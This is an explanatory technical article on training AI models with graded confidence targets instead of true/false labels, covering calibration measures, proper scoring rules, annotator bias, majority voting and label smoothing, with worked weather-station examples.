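# Training AI models on graded confidence instead of true/false labels

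## Training targets, calibration and scoring rules

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that come with answers. In most classification data, each example has one correct answer, and training pushes the model to put all of its probability there. A graded target replaces the true or false label with a probability, such as "70% likely". The choice matters because people act on the confidence that a model reports. In *ConfidenceBench*, a test of how far models' confidence can be trusted, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a wrong answer given with low confidence may still be useful, while one given with high confidence can do real harm.

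At a hypothetical weather station, rain follows a certain morning barometer reading 70% of the time. (*Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) uses nearly the same example.) On one such morning it rains, so the claim "it will rain today" enters the training data with the label "true", which records the outcome. Someone who knew the station's history could have labelled the claim "0.7" instead. That label is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim written as a probability between 0 and 1.

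### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the model gives "true" a score of 0.85 and "false" a score of 0. Then $e^{0.85}$ is about 2.34, $e^0$ is 1, and the probability of "true" is 2.34/3.34, or 0.70. Adding 5 to both scores would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

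A language model does the same thing with a much longer list of answers. Its classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) describes fine-tuning such a model on text as one classification problem per position. The model's confidence in the rain claim could therefore mean either the softmax probability of the token "true" after the question or its stated confidence, which is what it writes when someone asks how sure it is. A stated confidence of "70%" is itself a string of tokens, and it need not match the softmax probability.

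A hard target gives all the probability to one answer, such as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", while a soft target spreads it across answers, such as 0.7 for "true" and 0.3 for "false". *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses "soft targets" for probabilities that a large model supplies to a smaller one, but the term fits any target that spreads probability this way.

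### Cross-entropy and the Brier score

Training needs a number for how far the model's probabilities $q_k$ lie from the targets $t_k$. The usual one is cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_k t_k \ln q_k$$

With two answers, this becomes $-t\ln q-(1-t)\ln(1-q)$, where $t$ is the target probability of "true" and $q$ is the stated probability of "true". The Brier score is simpler. It is the squared difference $(q-y)^2$ between the stated probability and the outcome $y$, which is 1 or 0. Replacing $y$ with a soft target gives a squared-error training loss. The two losses for the rain claim are as follows.

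| Model's probability of "true" | Cross-entropy, target 1 | Cross-entropy, target 0.7 | Squared error, target 1 | Squared error, target 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.040 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.765 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 | 0.000 | 0.084 |

Against the hard target, both losses keep falling as the model approaches certainty. Against the soft target both are lowest at 0.7, and cross-entropy punishes the move from 0.9 to 0.99 severely. (Its minimum is 0.611 rather than zero because a 70/30 target has some spread of its own, which no prediction removes.)

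Hard targets don't always produce overconfidence. Ten such mornings should produce about seven labels of 1 and three of 0, and with that split the average cross-entropy equals the values in the target-0.7 column. A model that has to give all ten mornings the same probability will therefore learn to predict 0.7 without ever seeing a soft target. Overconfidence starts when the model is large enough to tell the mornings apart by incidental details and fit each label separately. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this in image classifiers, which can still lower the loss by raising their confidence once they classify nearly all their training examples correctly.

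### Why the true probability scores best

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is in. The rule is proper if stating the true probability $p$ gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of the concept in 1956. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines:

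$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\,(q-y)^2 &= p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\\ &= q^2-2pq+p\\ &= (q-p)^2+p(1-p)\end{aligned}$$

Only the first term of the last line depends on $q$, and it is zero only when $q=p$. The rest, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the rain claim, is the expected loss that remains even for a perfect forecaster. Cross-entropy against outcomes, also known as the logarithmic score, is strictly proper too, and minimising it is equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation.

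Two plausible alternatives fail to make the true probability the single best forecast. With absolute error, $|q-y|$, the expected penalty on the rain mornings is $0.7-0.4q$, which is lowest when the forecast claims certainty of rain. Accuracy, which counts right and wrong answers, treats any forecast above 0.5 as "rain", so forecasts of 0.7 and 0.99 have the same expected penalty of 0.3. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives accuracy as the standard example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper.

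All of this applies when predictions are scored against outcomes. If the target is a curator's credence, the model minimizes its loss by matching the curator's number, even if that number is wrong.

### Calibration and its measurement

Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts. In the definition of Guo and colleagues, a classifier with prediction $\hat Y$ and confidence $\hat P$ is perfectly calibrated when

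$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad\text{for every } p$$

so that of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 are correct. Nobody can check this exactly on finite data, since a model may never give the same probability twice. Evaluators therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence; perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. Huang and colleagues drew such diagrams for open-weight language models on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions were visibly more overconfident than the originals.

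Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_m$,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts. It gives 60 claims a probability of 0.7, and 36 of them (60%) turn out true, so the gap is 0.10. It gives the other 40, which are rain forecasts like the one above, a probability of 0.9, and 28 of them (70%) turn out true, so the gap is 0.20. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

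Taking the absolute value of the calibration error in each bin discards its direction, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. This matters for language models. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found them overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. The measured calibration error also depends on how many bins the evaluator chooses.

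Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give an example of a bad reliability table in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, attach a probability to each, and then try to resolve them. The model solved nine of the 87 problems that counted after an audit.

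| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The ECE is 0.513. The Brier score is 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Some of this error probably comes from the design, because the model kept only problems it rated at 0.5 or higher, and selecting high estimates tends to select overestimates.

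Temperature scaling can correct uniform overconfidence with little computation. After training, it divides all the scores by one constant before the softmax, using the constant that minimises cross-entropy on held-out examples. A constant of 2.6 would turn the 0.9 on the rain mornings into 0.7 without changing which answer comes first. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the method cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

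### The forecaster who always states the base rate

A forecaster can achieve low calibration error knowing only how often an event happens. Masnadi-Shirazi retells an example by the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg in which it rains on half of all days. One forecaster announces 50% every day, while another announces 100% on the days when it will rain and 0% on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

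The Brier score does separate the two forecasters, giving the constant one 0.25 and the other 0. It can do so because it is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss, a decomposition that *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces back to work by Sanders in 1963. Calibration loss measures the distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Refinement loss is the penalty for giving the same probability to cases that end differently. The constant forecaster has no calibration loss but the maximum refinement loss.

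The conjecture study shows the opposite pattern. The model's forecasts were very poor as probabilities, but they carried some information about which problems would be solved. In 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast (counting ties as half). Forecasting 0.103 for all 87 problems, the success rate known in hindsight, would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.09, but would not have helped anyone choose which problem to attack.

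ECE can rank an uninformative forecaster above a truthful one. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events with true probabilities scattered between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states each probability exactly never repeats a number, so every forecast is compared with a single outcome, and the ECE computed without wider bins is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE close to zero. They prove that replacing forecasts with their average never raises the error on any calibration measure then known, and construct a new measure, based on random splits of the forecasts into two bins, that truthful forecasts do minimise. Truthful forecasts also minimise the expected Brier score, but it doesn't measure calibration, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster of the rain mornings still scores 0.21.

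Published comparisons obscure this point. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score as their measure of calibration. They report that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model and Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated, but both scored 0.103, so the difference is too small to rely on. The lower end of their ranking is more informative, because five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

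### Chance and lack of knowledge

A single probability does not show whether uncertainty comes from chance, which researchers call aleatoric, or from lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may assign 50% to each answer in both cases, but could look up only the meaning of the word. Even for a coin toss, someone certain that the coin is fair and someone with no idea how it is weighted will both give heads a probability of one half.

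The line between chance and missing knowledge depends on the information available. If a satellite image is added to the barometer reading, the 70% mornings may split into some where rain is nearly certain and some where it is unlikely, in which case what looked like chance was due to a missing measurement. Specialists also disagree on definitions. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner that knows an event's probability is either 0 or 1 but not which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum under one common definition and close to the minimum under another.

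The textbook rule that more data removes epistemic uncertainty does not always hold. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small construction in which a hidden fact determines the outcome at one site but has no effect at another, and all the training data come from the second site. More data from the second site cannot reduce the uncertainty about the first, but a single observation at the first site removes it.

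When a language model answers factual questions, nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once the model has produced an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 1 or 0. A confidence of 70% must therefore describe what a predictor with limited information and computing power can tell, and it is tested by how often claims given 70% confidence turn out to be true.

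### Where graded targets come from

Developers don't know the true frequency for each training example, so they need another source for a soft target such as a 0.7 probability of rain. Label smoothing produces soft targets by taking a fixed share of probability away from every hard label, regardless of the example. People can also supply a target, as when seven of ten annotators say "rain" or one meteorologist writes down a credence. In distillation, the targets are another model's softmax probabilities. Developers can also use market prices, such as 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it rains.

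These numbers look alike in a data file, but some are much more reliable than others. The first question is whether training on graded targets makes a model's probabilities accurate and its reports of its own uncertainty honest. The second is whether this training passes the overconfidence of the people and systems that set the targets into the model, in a form that is harder to detect. A label of 1 on an uncertain claim is an obvious simplification, but 0.9 looks like a considered estimate even if only 70% of such claims are true.

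## What a model learns when the target is a credence

Suppose the curator at the weather station is overconfident and writes 0.9 for every morning when the barometer reading means a 70% chance of rain. A model trained on those labels will learn to state 0.9. The calculation that shows this also covers curators who disagree with each other or know more than the model does.

### The minimiser

Let $x$ stand for what the model can see of a case (here the barometer reading), $c$ for the credence on the label and $q$ for the probability that the model states. The same curator may write 0.85 one morning and 0.95 the next, so $c$ can vary between cases with the same $x$. Call its average over those cases $\bar c(x)$. The expected cross-entropy at $x$ is

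$$L(q)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[-c\ln q-(1-c)\ln(1-q)\,\big|\,x\bigr]=-\bar c(x)\ln q-(1-\bar c(x))\ln(1-q)$$

The second step works because the loss is linear in the target, so only the average credence matters. The derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{dq}=\frac{q-\bar c(x)}{q\,(1-q)}$$

which is negative below $\bar c(x)$ and positive above it. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at $q=\bar c(x)$. Squared error has its minimum at the same place.

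The same argument works if the outcome $y$ replaces the credence $c$. The average is then the share of such cases in which the claim is true, so the loss is lowest at the true frequency $p(x)$. Cross-entropy is thus proper for the true frequency when the targets are outcomes, but for the curator's belief when they are credences. A model trained on credences does best by predicting the curator's average credence, even where that differs from the true frequency.

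Averaging can correct for a curator who has more information than the model. On mornings when the barometer alone supports a credence of 0.7, a curator who also has a satellite image might write 0.95 two thirds of the time and 0.2 the rest. If those numbers are right, a model given only the barometer reading learns their average, 0.70, which is the correct credence given its information. A curator with less information than the model is a problem even when perfectly calibrated. One who always writes the base rate of 0.3 teaches the model to output 0.3 on those same mornings.

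All this assumes that the model pools data from similar mornings. A model that memorises each morning's label becomes overconfident if the labels are outcomes, but still states 0.9 if they are credences.

### Outcomes, credences and hard judgements

Many datasets record only an annotator's verdict, 1 if they judge a claim more likely true than not and 0 otherwise, rather than an outcome or a credence. On the rain mornings, the curator's 0.9 becomes a 1 every time, which pushes the model towards certainty. The last two columns below show each model's score against actual rain.

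| Training labels | Labels on ten such mornings | Model learns | Expected Brier score | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | seven 1s, three 0s | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| Credences | ten 0.9s | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| Hard judgements | ten 1s | 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite |

An outcome and a hard judgement look identical in a data file, but the outcome labels include zeros for the three dry mornings, which lower the model's prediction, while the curator's verdicts include no zeros. Training on the curator's overconfident credence also does a good deal of damage, though less than training on the same curator's verdict would. A model that outputs 0.9 every day gets the same Brier score as one that outputs 0.5 every day.

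An overconfident credence is still closer to the true rate than a true/false verdict is, as long as it stops short of 0 or 1. An underconfident credence can be further away. If a curator says 0.6 about claims that are true 95% of the time, the credence is off by 0.35, while the verdict "true", which counts as 1, is off by only 0.05. For a credence above one half, the verdict "true" is closer when the true rate exceeds the midpoint between the credence and 1. For a credence of 0.9, the true rate has to be above 0.95.

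A developer can't detect the curator's error using held-out data if the curator labelled those data as well. If the labels are 0.9 and the true value is 0.7, a model that outputs 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.325 on the test set and a model that outputs 0.7 has 0.441, so a developer who picked the model with the lower loss would reject the accurate one.

A majority vote is also a hard judgement, and it hides disagreement. If each of 11 annotators independently says "rain" 70% of the time, the majority says "rain" 92% of the time, and a model trained on the majority label learns a probability of 0.92. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a general version for logistic regression. A model fitted to every annotator's label separately recovers the annotators' probabilities. If it is fitted to the majority labels of $m$ annotators instead, it still finds the right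 dividing line between the classes, but it inflates the log-odds by a factor that grows like $\sqrt m$, so adding annotators makes it more overconfident.

On 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each labeled by 39 crowd workers, training on all the labels gave better accuracy and calibration than training on majority labels, both measured against the workers' own answers. When the annotators' probabilities do not follow the curve the model assumes, majority labels still inflate the model's scores, but they have an advantage. Adding annotators then keeps making the dividing line fitted to majority labels more precise, while the precision of the line fitted to all the labels stops improving.

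A subjective question may have no outcome that could prove the labels wrong. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* that for ambiguous data the spread of annotators' answers is the ground truth, and that reducing it to one label makes a model falsely confident. The average credence is the right target for such data, but not for forecasts of rain or most factual claims.

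### Noise against bias

Outcomes are unbiased but noisy. One rainy morning suggests a probability of 1 and one dry morning suggests 0, and neither is close to 0.7. The average of $n$ independent outcomes has the right expected value and a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, or $0.21/n$ for the rain mornings. A curator who always writes 0.9 adds no noise but has a bias $b$ of 0.2, and a squared bias of 0.04 that no amount of data reduces. In expected squared error, outcomes win when

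$$n>\frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

For this curator the right-hand side is 5.25, so outcomes are the better teacher from six mornings on. Better curators are much harder to beat:

| Curator's credence (true rate 0.7) | Bias | Number of outcomes needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 5.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 84 |
| 0.71 | 0.01 | 2,100 |

The calculation assumes that the $n$ cases are independent, that they share one true probability and that the model averages over exactly those cases. It also assumes that the curator makes the same error each time. Random errors in the credences would mostly average out, as noise in outcomes does. Nobody can do this calculation for a real dataset, because it requires the true rate and $n$ is not clearly defined for a neural network, but the formula is still a useful guide. A common type of claim may have thousands of similar cases, and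 training on outcomes should then give a smaller error than training on credences from any curator with a noticeable bias. For an obscure claim with no similar cases, $n$ is about 1, and the curator who is off by 0.2 has a squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the single outcome.

A target that mixes the curator's credence with the outcomes can be more accurate than either alone. With six outcomes, weighting the curator's 0.9 at 47% and the outcomes at 53% gives an expected squared error of about 0.019, roughly half the error of either one. The best weight on the credence falls towards zero as outcomes accumulate. Again, choosing the weight well requires some idea of the curator's bias.

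*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) proves more general results on both noise and bias. Its soft targets come from a teacher model, but the proofs apply to any source of probabilities. If the targets are the true probabilities, a given model's average training loss has the same expected value as with outcome labels, and its variance is never larger. For example, suppose a model predicts a 0.9 chance of rain on the rain mornings, when the true probability is 0.7. With outcome labels, its loss is 0.105 when it rains and 2.303 when it doesn't. With a label of 0.7, its loss is always 0.765, the average of those two losses weighted by the probabilities of rain and no rain.

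For imperfect targets $t(x)$, their bound on the gap between the training loss $\tilde R$ on $N$ examples and the true expected loss $R$ has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde R-R)^2\bigr]\;\le\;\frac{V}{N}+C\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert t(x)-p(x)\rVert\bigr)^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of the loss on one example and $C$ is a constant. More data shrinks only the first term, so with enough data the quality of the targets decides. Menon and colleagues caution that the bound may be loose, and it is only an upper limit on the harm. They also trained a linear classifier on synthetic data with known probabilities, using between five and 500 examples. True probabilities gave clearly higher accuracy than outcome labels when examples were scarce, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew.

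Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give a real case of bias, this time towards too much doubt. In the image dataset CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled a shrunken, low-resolution copy of each picture, whereas the original labels came from full-size pictures. The doubt in those soft labels implies a minimum error rate for any classifier, but an existing image model has a lower error rate than that. Adding more annotators would not have removed this bias, because they would have seen the same small pictures.

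### Clean and noisy soft labels in a simulation

de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, compared soft labels with outcomes directly, using data for which they knew the true probabilities. They drew points in a plane from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, one for each class, and tried to recover the centre of the first cluster. With hard labels, which recorded the cluster that each point really came from, they averaged the points of that class. With soft labels, they averaged all the points and weighted each by its true probability of belonging to the class. They varied the sample from 4 to 10,000 points and the share of the first class from 1% to 50%, and repeated each setting 100,000 times.

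Clean soft labels gave better estimates than hard labels at every sample size, though the advantage shrank towards zero as sample size increased. The advantage was greater when the classes were more unequal in size, because a rare class has few hard-labelled points of its own.

They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels, cut off values below 0 or above 1, and left the hard labels clean. The noisy soft labels still helped in small samples, but in larger ones they did worse than the hard labels at every level of imbalance. The curves for the different levels met at around 50 points, and beyond that the hard labels' advantage was larger for rarer classes.

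De Vries and Thierens explain the reversal by saying that many clean hard labels together convey what one soft label does. Cutting off the noisy values at 0 probably matters too. Noise that averages to zero should largely cancel out in a large sample, since only the average credence counts, but the cut-off pushes the average up. A true probability of 0.01 becomes about 0.045 on average. With a rare class, most points have probabilities that small, so the noise acts as a bias that extra data do not remove.

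### Four shapes of miscalibration

Human errors in probability judgement are not simply random scatter. De Vries and Thierens take four patterns from the psychological literature and model them with one formula. If $p$ is the true probability, the annotator states

$$\hat p(p)=p+\frac{\beta}{\epsilon}\,\sin(\epsilon\pi p)$$

The size of $\beta$ sets the strength of the distortion. With $\epsilon=1$, the sine is positive between 0 and 1, so the whole curve moves up or down depending on the sign of $\beta$. With $\epsilon=2$, the sine is positive below one half and negative above it, so a positive $\beta$ pulls probabilities towards one half. Modelling over-extremity, where someone's probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, therefore requires a negative $\beta$.

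| Shape | $\epsilon$ | Sign of $\beta$ | Stated when truth is 0.3 | Stated when truth is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-prediction (too high) | 1 | + | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Under-prediction (too low) | 1 | − | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Over-extremity (too extreme) | 2 | − | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Under-extremity (too moderate) | 2 | + | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The figures use a strength of 0.3, the highest in the experiments. The curator who writes 0.9 instead of 0.7 fits the over-prediction curve at a strength of about 0.25. Over-extremity at full strength raises 0.7 only to 0.84. The two patterns differ most on unlikely claims, where an over-predicting curator raises 0.3 to more than 0.5 and an over-extreme one lowers it to 0.16.

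### Seventeen datasets and six kinds of noise

Real datasets rarely come with true probabilities, so de Vries and Thierens generated them for 17 public datasets, including records of loan applicants, diabetes patients and wines. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on each dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. Then they hid some of the input features, filled in the missing values 1,000 times by sampling, and counted how often the forest predicted each class. Those frequencies are the correct soft labels for a learner that cannot see the hidden features. They hid few features to create a version with low uncertainty and many to create one with high uncertainty.

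Next they distorted the soft labels in six ways. Four used the shapes in the table to change the probability of the leading class. The other two were conventional noise models, which move probability to the other classes either evenly or in proportions that depend on the class. A random factor made every distortion stronger on some labels than on others. They raised the strength in six steps to 0.3, but the scale means something different for each kind of distortion, so the results cannot show which kind is worst.

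De Vries and Thierens trained models on soft labels and on hard labels. For soft labels, they entered each example once per class, weighted by that class's probability in the label. For logistic regression, this is the same as training with cross-entropy against a soft target. For hard labels, they kept only the most probable class. They tested both with logistic regression, a support vector machine, naive Bayes and decision trees, as single models and as ensembles that average many models, on 250 random splits into training and test data.

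The experiment derived its hard labels from the same distorted soft labels, so it compares training on the curator's credences with training on the curator's verdicts. It does not use outcomes as training labels.

De Vries and Thierens scored the models on AUC and total variation distance. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases, here against the clean hard labels. Total variation distance measures how far the model's probabilities are from the clean soft labels. With two classes, it is the absolute difference between the predicted probability of one class and that class's soft label, so a prediction of 0.9 for a soft label of 0.7 gives a distance of 0.2. The table compares the soft-label ensembles with the hard-label ones.

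| Distortion | Uncertainty | By AUC | By distance to the true soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | both levels | soft better with three of four classifiers | soft better with three of four classifiers |
| Four miscalibration shapes | high | soft better | soft better |
| Four miscalibration shapes | low | soft better | about even |
| Two random kinds | high | soft better | varies by classifier, hard better overall |
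| Two random kinds | low | about even, hard sometimes slightly ahead under strong noise | hard better under strong noise |

Models trained on soft labels generally lost slightly more performance to noise than those trained on hard labels, but they started from a higher level. Naive Bayes is the exception in the first row, because its differences were not statistically significant. Single soft-label models using the support vector machine did badly even on clean labels, so the good results come mainly from ensembles.

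A biased target does not always produce an equally biased model, at least when the learner has a bias of its own. In the low-uncertainty data, mild over-prediction and over-extremity in the labels brought the soft-label ensembles closer to the true probabilities. An average of many models tends to be too moderate, and the overly extreme labels probably offset some of that. Mild miscalibration also often raised the AUC of the hard-label learners.

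These results favour recording a curator's credence over recording a verdict, most clearly where cases are uncertain and the curator's errors are systematic. They do not show that credences can replace outcomes. (The same paper's test on doctors' labels for urinary infections has no independent record of the truth.)

### Why AUC cannot register inherited overconfidence

The 71% in the study of mathematical conjectures was an AUC, the share of pairs of one true and one false claim in which the true claim has the higher forecast. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. A strictly increasing distortion $g$ preserves that order, since $g(a)>g(b)$ exactly when $a>b$, so it leaves the AUC unchanged.

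All four shapes preserve order at the strengths in the experiment. The slope of the curve is $1+\beta\pi\cos(\epsilon\pi p)$, which stays positive as long as $\beta$ lies between about −0.318 and 0.318. (The random factor does scramble individual labels somewhat.)

A model learns one number for each of three equally large groups of claims, which are true 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. The table shows what it learns from the true rates, from credences with over-prediction at strength 0.3, and from the verdicts that follow from those credences.

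| Targets | Model's three forecasts | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.678 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Over-predicting credences | 0.54, 0.80, 0.94 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 0.293 |
| Verdicts from those credences | 1, 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The overconfident credences raise the ECE from zero to 0.262 but don't change the AUC. The verdicts remove the ranking, because all three credences are above one half and every claim gets the label "true". AUC therefore reflects the ranking information lost with verdicts but not the overconfidence that credences pass on, so the strong AUC results for soft labels on the 17 datasets are no evidence that the models avoided their annotators' miscalibration. The distances to the true soft labels are relevant evidence, and by that measure the advantage of soft labels was less consistent.

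AUC changes when a curator is overconfident about only some subjects. If political claims with a true rate of 0.6 are labeled 0.8, while weather claims with a true rate of 0.7 are labeled 0.7, the model ranks the political claims above the weather claims and the AUC falls. A uniform distortion is harder to notice but easier to undo. Ushio and colleagues show that isotonic calibration, which requires observed outcomes and fits a never-decreasing curve from the soft labels to them, gives a consistent estimate of the lowest achievable error rate if the soft labels are in the right order.

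## Label smoothing

Label smoothing is the easiest way to get soft targets, because it needs no annotators, forecasts or second model. A developer chooses a small number, ε, takes that share of the probability from every hard target and spreads it evenly over all the possible answers.

### The formula

If there are $K$ possible answers and the hard target for answer $k$ is $t_k$ (1 or 0), the smoothed target is

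$$t_k^{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,t_k+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Suppose the weather station sorts days into four classes: sun, cloud, rain and snow. With ε at 0.1, the target for rain on a day labeled "rain" is 0.9 plus a quarter of the remaining 0.1, or 0.925. The target for each other class is 0.025. A model matches these targets when its score for rain is 3.61 higher than each of its other scores, since $\ln(0.925/0.025)=3.61$, whereas no finite gap is large enough to match a hard target.

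Random mislabelling has the same effect on average as label smoothing. If a developer redrew each label with probability 0.1, choosing equally among all four classes, about 92.5% of rainy days would still have the label "rain". Cross-entropy depends only on the average target, so a model that treats similar days alike would learn the same probabilities either way.

The smoothed loss also splits into ordinary cross-entropy and a penalty for straying from the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every answer $1/K$:

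$$L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)\Bigl(-\sum_k t_k\ln q_k\Bigr)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)+\varepsilon\ln K$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)=\sum_k \frac1K\ln\frac{1/K}{q_k}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities $q$ are uniform and grows without limit as any of them approaches zero. The last term is a constant. These are the parts for the rainy day, with the remaining probability split equally among the other three classes:

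| Model's probability of rain | Cross-entropy, hard target | Divergence from uniform | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.430 | 0.503 |
| 0.925 | 0.078 | 1.400 | 0.349 |
| 0.970 | 0.030 | 2.075 | 0.374 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 4.619 | 0.601 |

Going from 0.925 to 0.999 saves 0.069 on the cross-entropy part, after weighting by 0.9, and adds 0.322 to the weighted penalty.

### The same doubt for every example

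Label smoothing adjusts every label by the same amount, so a target of 0.925 doesn't reflect a judgment about the individual example, even though it looks like a credence. If the label is "rain", a day of heavy rain and a day with a few disputed drops both get 0.925. In a set of factual claims, the label for a claim about the capital of France is smoothed as much as the label for a claim about the cause of a contested historical event.

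A model that pools similar cases learns the average smoothed target, $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon/K$, where $p$ is the share of those cases with that label and $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes and ε at 0.1, it learns 0.68 for the rain mornings instead of 0.7, and 0.95 for claims that are always true. Smoothing therefore makes a well-fitted model slightly underconfident. It improves calibration only when something else, such as memorising labels, has made the model overconfident and ε roughly matches the excess.

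Label smoothing corrects poorly for a curator's overconfidence. If the curator labels all ten mornings "rain", smoothing with an ε of 0.1 lowers the model's forecast from 1 to 0.95. Lowering it to 0.7 would take an ε of 0.6, and the model would then also assign 0.7 to claims that are certain.

### Image classifiers and translation

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 to make an image classifier called Inception more accurate. It lowered the error rate slightly, from 23.1% to 22.8%, on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation also adopted it. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) examined how it affects calibration and compared it with temperature scaling, the one-constant correction that developers apply after training.

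| Task | ECE, hard targets | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, smoothing | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.1 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.1 |

Smoothing removed much of the error in all three cases, though temperature scaling always did at least slightly better. (They did not tune ε extensively on ImageNet.)

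In the translation experiment, the smoothed model produced better translations and had a lower ECE than the model trained on hard targets, but its cross-entropy on held-out text was worse, and no choice of temperature closed the gap. ECE measures only the calibration of the model's confidence in its top answer, while cross-entropy evaluates the whole forecast, so a model can have a well-calibrated first choice even though its probabilities as a whole are less informative.

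Müller and colleagues found a related loss when they used smoothed models as teachers in distillation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a teacher trained on hard targets had a test error of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing was better, at 0.59%, but its student was worse, at 0.91%. The teachers also differed in that only the one with hard targets used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, students of smoothed teachers also did no better than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher, and sometimes did worse.

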